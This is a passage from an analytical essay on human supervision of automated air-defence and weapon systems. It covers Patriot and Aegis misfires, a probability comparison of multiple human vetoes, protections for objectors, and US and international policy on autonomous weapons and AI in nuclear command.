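Hawley doubts that training can solve the whole problem. He thinks it is, in many respects, unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He sees more hope in organisations such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, which manage dangerous work with few accidents by staying constantly wary of small errors. He did not think Patriot units worked this way. Several of the successful organisations had to build their own subcultures, often in conflict with the larger organisations they belonged to.

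### Faults that come before the operator

*Machine Failing*, published in the Texas National Security Review, argues that efforts to improve crews start too late. It cites a study of military aviation accidents that found 70 to 90 percent of the decisions affecting safety came in the concept stage, before anyone had built the system.

It mainly criticises the "waterfall" method, in which developers fix the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence, and hear from users mostly at the end. By then the controls may be confusing, and developers may have missed hazards because they didn't know how soldiers would use the equipment. They may also know about a hazard but find it too expensive to fix. According to Hawley, an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect could land on it and change the settings. The Army issued the panel anyway because it had already spent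 so much on it.

In the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after the Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept it. Patriot's tracking became less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without a restart. A human veto could not have helped, because it can only stop a system from firing.

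The article's example of a better way of working is planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which developers revised repeatedly with its users. This is only one favourable case, and the software did not control a weapon. The accidents in the article are also well-known failures, and it doesn't compare them with systems that were built in the same way but caused no accidents. The article makes a good case that design faults came before the crews' mistakes, but it can't show how much each contributed.

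However that blame is divided, fixing a fault in the system protects every crew, including a tired or badly trained one. If Patriot's programmers had used narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, the Tornado would probably have been safe no matter how much the crew trusted the system.

Frequent revision has a drawback too, because operators' knowledge goes out of date. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars over an automatic steering feature and sent their owners a software update with more warnings to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues report that drivers received a written summary, which they could ignore, and no training. Four months later, the American road-safety regulator began investigating the update. An army that updates its weapons often would have to retrain its crews just as often, or they would be supervising a system they no longer understood.

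### Three people who can each refuse

Adding people can make a refusal more likely. Suppose that each person rejects a wrong order with probability 0.3, and that any one refusal stops it. The order goes through only if everyone accepts it. For three people who decide independently, the chance of that is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

so they stop about 66 percent of wrong orders, compared with 30 percent for one person.

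Now suppose that nine times out of ten all three are looking at the same false picture and react to it as one person would, and that they judge independently only the tenth time. They then stop

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.657 = 0.336,

or about 34 percent. Two extra people have added almost nothing.

The same people will also block some right orders. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, three independent people block about 14 percent.

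| Arrangement | Wrong orders stopped | Right orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 5% |
| Three independent people, any of whom can refuse | 66% | 14% |
| Three people who usually share one picture, any of whom can refuse | 34% | 6% |
| Three independent people, two of whom must refuse | 22% | 0.7% |

When most people tend to accept a wrong order, a majority vote is less likely to stop it than one person acting alone, because the majority can outvote a dissenter.

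In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how his platoon came to share a false picture of a battle. In August 2009 he was leading US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. The reports were less independent than they seemed. The intercepts gave everyone a reason to expect an enemy but didn't identify the people the snipers saw, and the machine gunners may have been confirming what they had just heard.

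The value of adding people also depends on the threat. In the calculation for Patriot in Iraq, there were nine real ballistic missiles and 4.1 false tracks. Replacing one person with three independent ones would stop about 1.5 more wrong shots but let through about 0.8 more missiles. If a wrong shot kills ten people and a missed missile kills 1,000, the change would save about 15 lives but lose more than 800.

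For apparent anti-radiation missiles, the balance is reversed. With 4.1 false tracks and a one-in-ten chance of a single real missile, the extra people would save about three airmen, with an expected loss of about one-twentieth of a soldier's life. Extra people would also be valuable for a nuclear launch, where acting on a false alarm is at least as bad as responding late to a real attack. But the gain in each case depends on giving people separate information, since three officers watching copies of one display would produce results close to those in the table's third row.

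### Protecting people who object

A second person adds little if objecting is useless or dangerous. When an officer on the Vincennes said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, the only reply was a raised hand, and nobody checked further. Petrov was questioned about his logbook after he had correctly judged an alarm to be false.

Britain's Post Office treated people who disagreed with a machine far worse. Kahn and colleagues recount that a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, mostly because their employer believed the computer's figures even though it was unlikely that so many of them were thieves. The accused were the people best placed to know that the system was wrong.

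Telling people to speak up is not enough. The US Navy already expected "forceful backup" from its sailors in 2024, but investigators found that Gettysburg's crew and strike group had failed to provide it. A more promising rule would make an objection trigger a set action. Under such a rule, someone on Vincennes could have required a fresh reading of the airliner's altitude before the shot, without having to convince Rogers of anything. The check would have taken seconds, and the first objection came nearly three minutes before launch. On the Soviet submarine B-130, the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo could similarly rely on a rule about headquarters' permission.

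Protection has to cover people whose refusals turn out to be wrong, not only those lucky enough to be right. That is hard to accept after a disaster like Pearl Harbor, where Lieutenant Tyler dismissed the radar report. A fair inquiry would ask whether the person made the checks that were available. Tyler might still have failed that test, since he apparently never asked how many aircraft the radar had detected. The evidence for protecting people who refuse comes from individual cases and is weaker than the evidence for training, which researchers have at least tested on volunteers.

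### When many missiles arrive at once

All these arrangements take time, and a mass attack may leave none. If 20 missiles arrive over two minutes and an operator needs 15 seconds to check and approve each shot, the operator can approve only eight shots. The other 12 missiles will get through unless the system can fire by itself.

The usual proposal, matching the mode to the threat, is sensible if the computer labels the threat correctly. The Army's 2020 manual allows automatic mode only for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. In 2003, however, Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the Hornet a ballistic missile, so this rule would have permitted automatic fire at both aircraft.

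It would be safer to choose the firing mode according to conditions around the battery. A commander could allow automatic fire for a limited time in a particular area, when the enemy is known to be launching many missiles and friendly aircraft are staying out. The commander would then decide before the attack, when there is time to think. But pilots would lose the use of that airspace, perhaps when troops on the ground need air support. By this test, the case for automatic fire in Iraq in 2003 was weak, because the enemy launched few missiles and friendly aircraft were flying throughout the area.

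An operator could also approve several targets together. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already allows a person to select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. One approval could cover a salvo but exclude any track that appeared elsewhere. Just Security points out that the Pentagon does not say how narrowly an operator must define such a group. A broad definition could include a friendly jet flying in the same area.

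### What do official promises secure?

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and replaced with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the department's policy.

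Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels". Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations saying the phrase is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable, given how differently extra vetoes affect ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but it also makes the standard hard to fail. Hawley made the same complaint about "positive human control", the undefined requirement that applied to Patriot.

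Some of the directive's more specific provisions address real failures. The controls must clearly indicate which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. A display that met this standard might have warned the officer in 2003 that readying a launcher would fire it. The system must also give clear feedback on its status, which Gettysburg's crew did not have. The armed services have to train operators and test weapons under realistic conditions.

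However, the directive sets no minimum time for a decision. It calls for data sources that people can understand and audit, but not for evidence from outside the system. It requires training but does not specify how often a trained operator should be able to catch a wrong label.

The directive's toughest safeguard requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and to repeat the review if a weapon's intended environment or targets change substantially. The repeat review might have caught the transfer to Patriot of Safeguard's automatic logic, which was designed for nuclear war at the edge of space. But the directive exempts from review supervised systems that defend bases and ships against urgent or mass attacks. That exemption seems to cover Patriot and Aegis, the weapons with the longest record of shooting down the wrong aircraft, though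 they still have to meet the testing and design rules.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave the deadline as early September. There was no public sign of a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition describes a veto but again doesn't specify how much time or information the person should have.

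Congress may set more specific requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill would require a means of stopping each system, "adequate monitoring data" for the people in control, and military records of how the system selected its targets.

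The draft's most useful provision may be a register of failures and near misses, which could begin to show how many errors people have had a chance to catch. Patriot units in different countries might also have learned about the false tracks sooner if they had shared such a register. The register would work only if crews reported their own close calls, so they would need protection when they did. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

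In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, which calls for human control and oversight. Neither text sets a minimum decision time or a training standard, or requires a separate source of evidence, so a president who had three minutes and one faulty display would still satisfy the wording of the American-Chinese statement.

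The Senate draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill. The ban also would not cover the warning a president relies on when making the decision. American guidance from 2024 went further and told agencies not to remove people from steps critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the policy that included this guidance. It also ordered replacement rules and a classified annex, which may contain a similar limit.

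### When AI supplies the warning and the evidence

AI could make some of these mistakes less likely. Ramos thinks his 2009 decision might have gone differently if software had combined the reports and flagged contradictions between them. In the Vincennes and Hornet cases, the correct information existed, but people did not connect it in time. The same kind of software could have compared what Vincennes's crew were saying with the altitude Aegis was recording, or matched the Hornet that Patriot was tracking to the early-warning aircraft's report.

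Ramos opposes letting machines make the final decision in ground combat, where soldiers must judge people's intentions in confusing surroundings. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace. The record of air defence is a reason for caution even there, since missiles hit Flight 655 in an established air lane and the Tornado as it followed a published return route.

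A veto is less likely to work when the operator can see only the AI's conclusion. In November 1979, officers recognised that an attack warning was false because the satellites and radars also sent data to them directly. If one AI system had gathered those data, judged that an attack was under way and summarised its reasons, the officers might have had no separate data to check it against. A convincing list of sources would not help if the system had misread them all in the same way. In experiments, explanations did little to help people reject an AI's wrong advice, and an AI that saw a doctor's diagnosis first tended to repeat it.

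A second AI is a better check if it uses different sensors and does not see the first one's answer. Two systems that share data or training may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be about as weak as evidence as that of the three command posts in 1979. It would also help to let the second system delay a shot or call for a human check, but never start an attack. Its errors could then let real threats through, which limits how much a crew could rely on it during a missile salvo, but it could not shoot down an airliner by itself.

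Current policy only partly covers software of this kind. The Pentagon's directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program that assembles the evidence for a strike could fall outside it. Just Security reports that in the war with Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after the firing of a weapon. An operator may still have to approve each strike, and may follow every rule for doing so, but know only what a program outside those rules has selected about the target.
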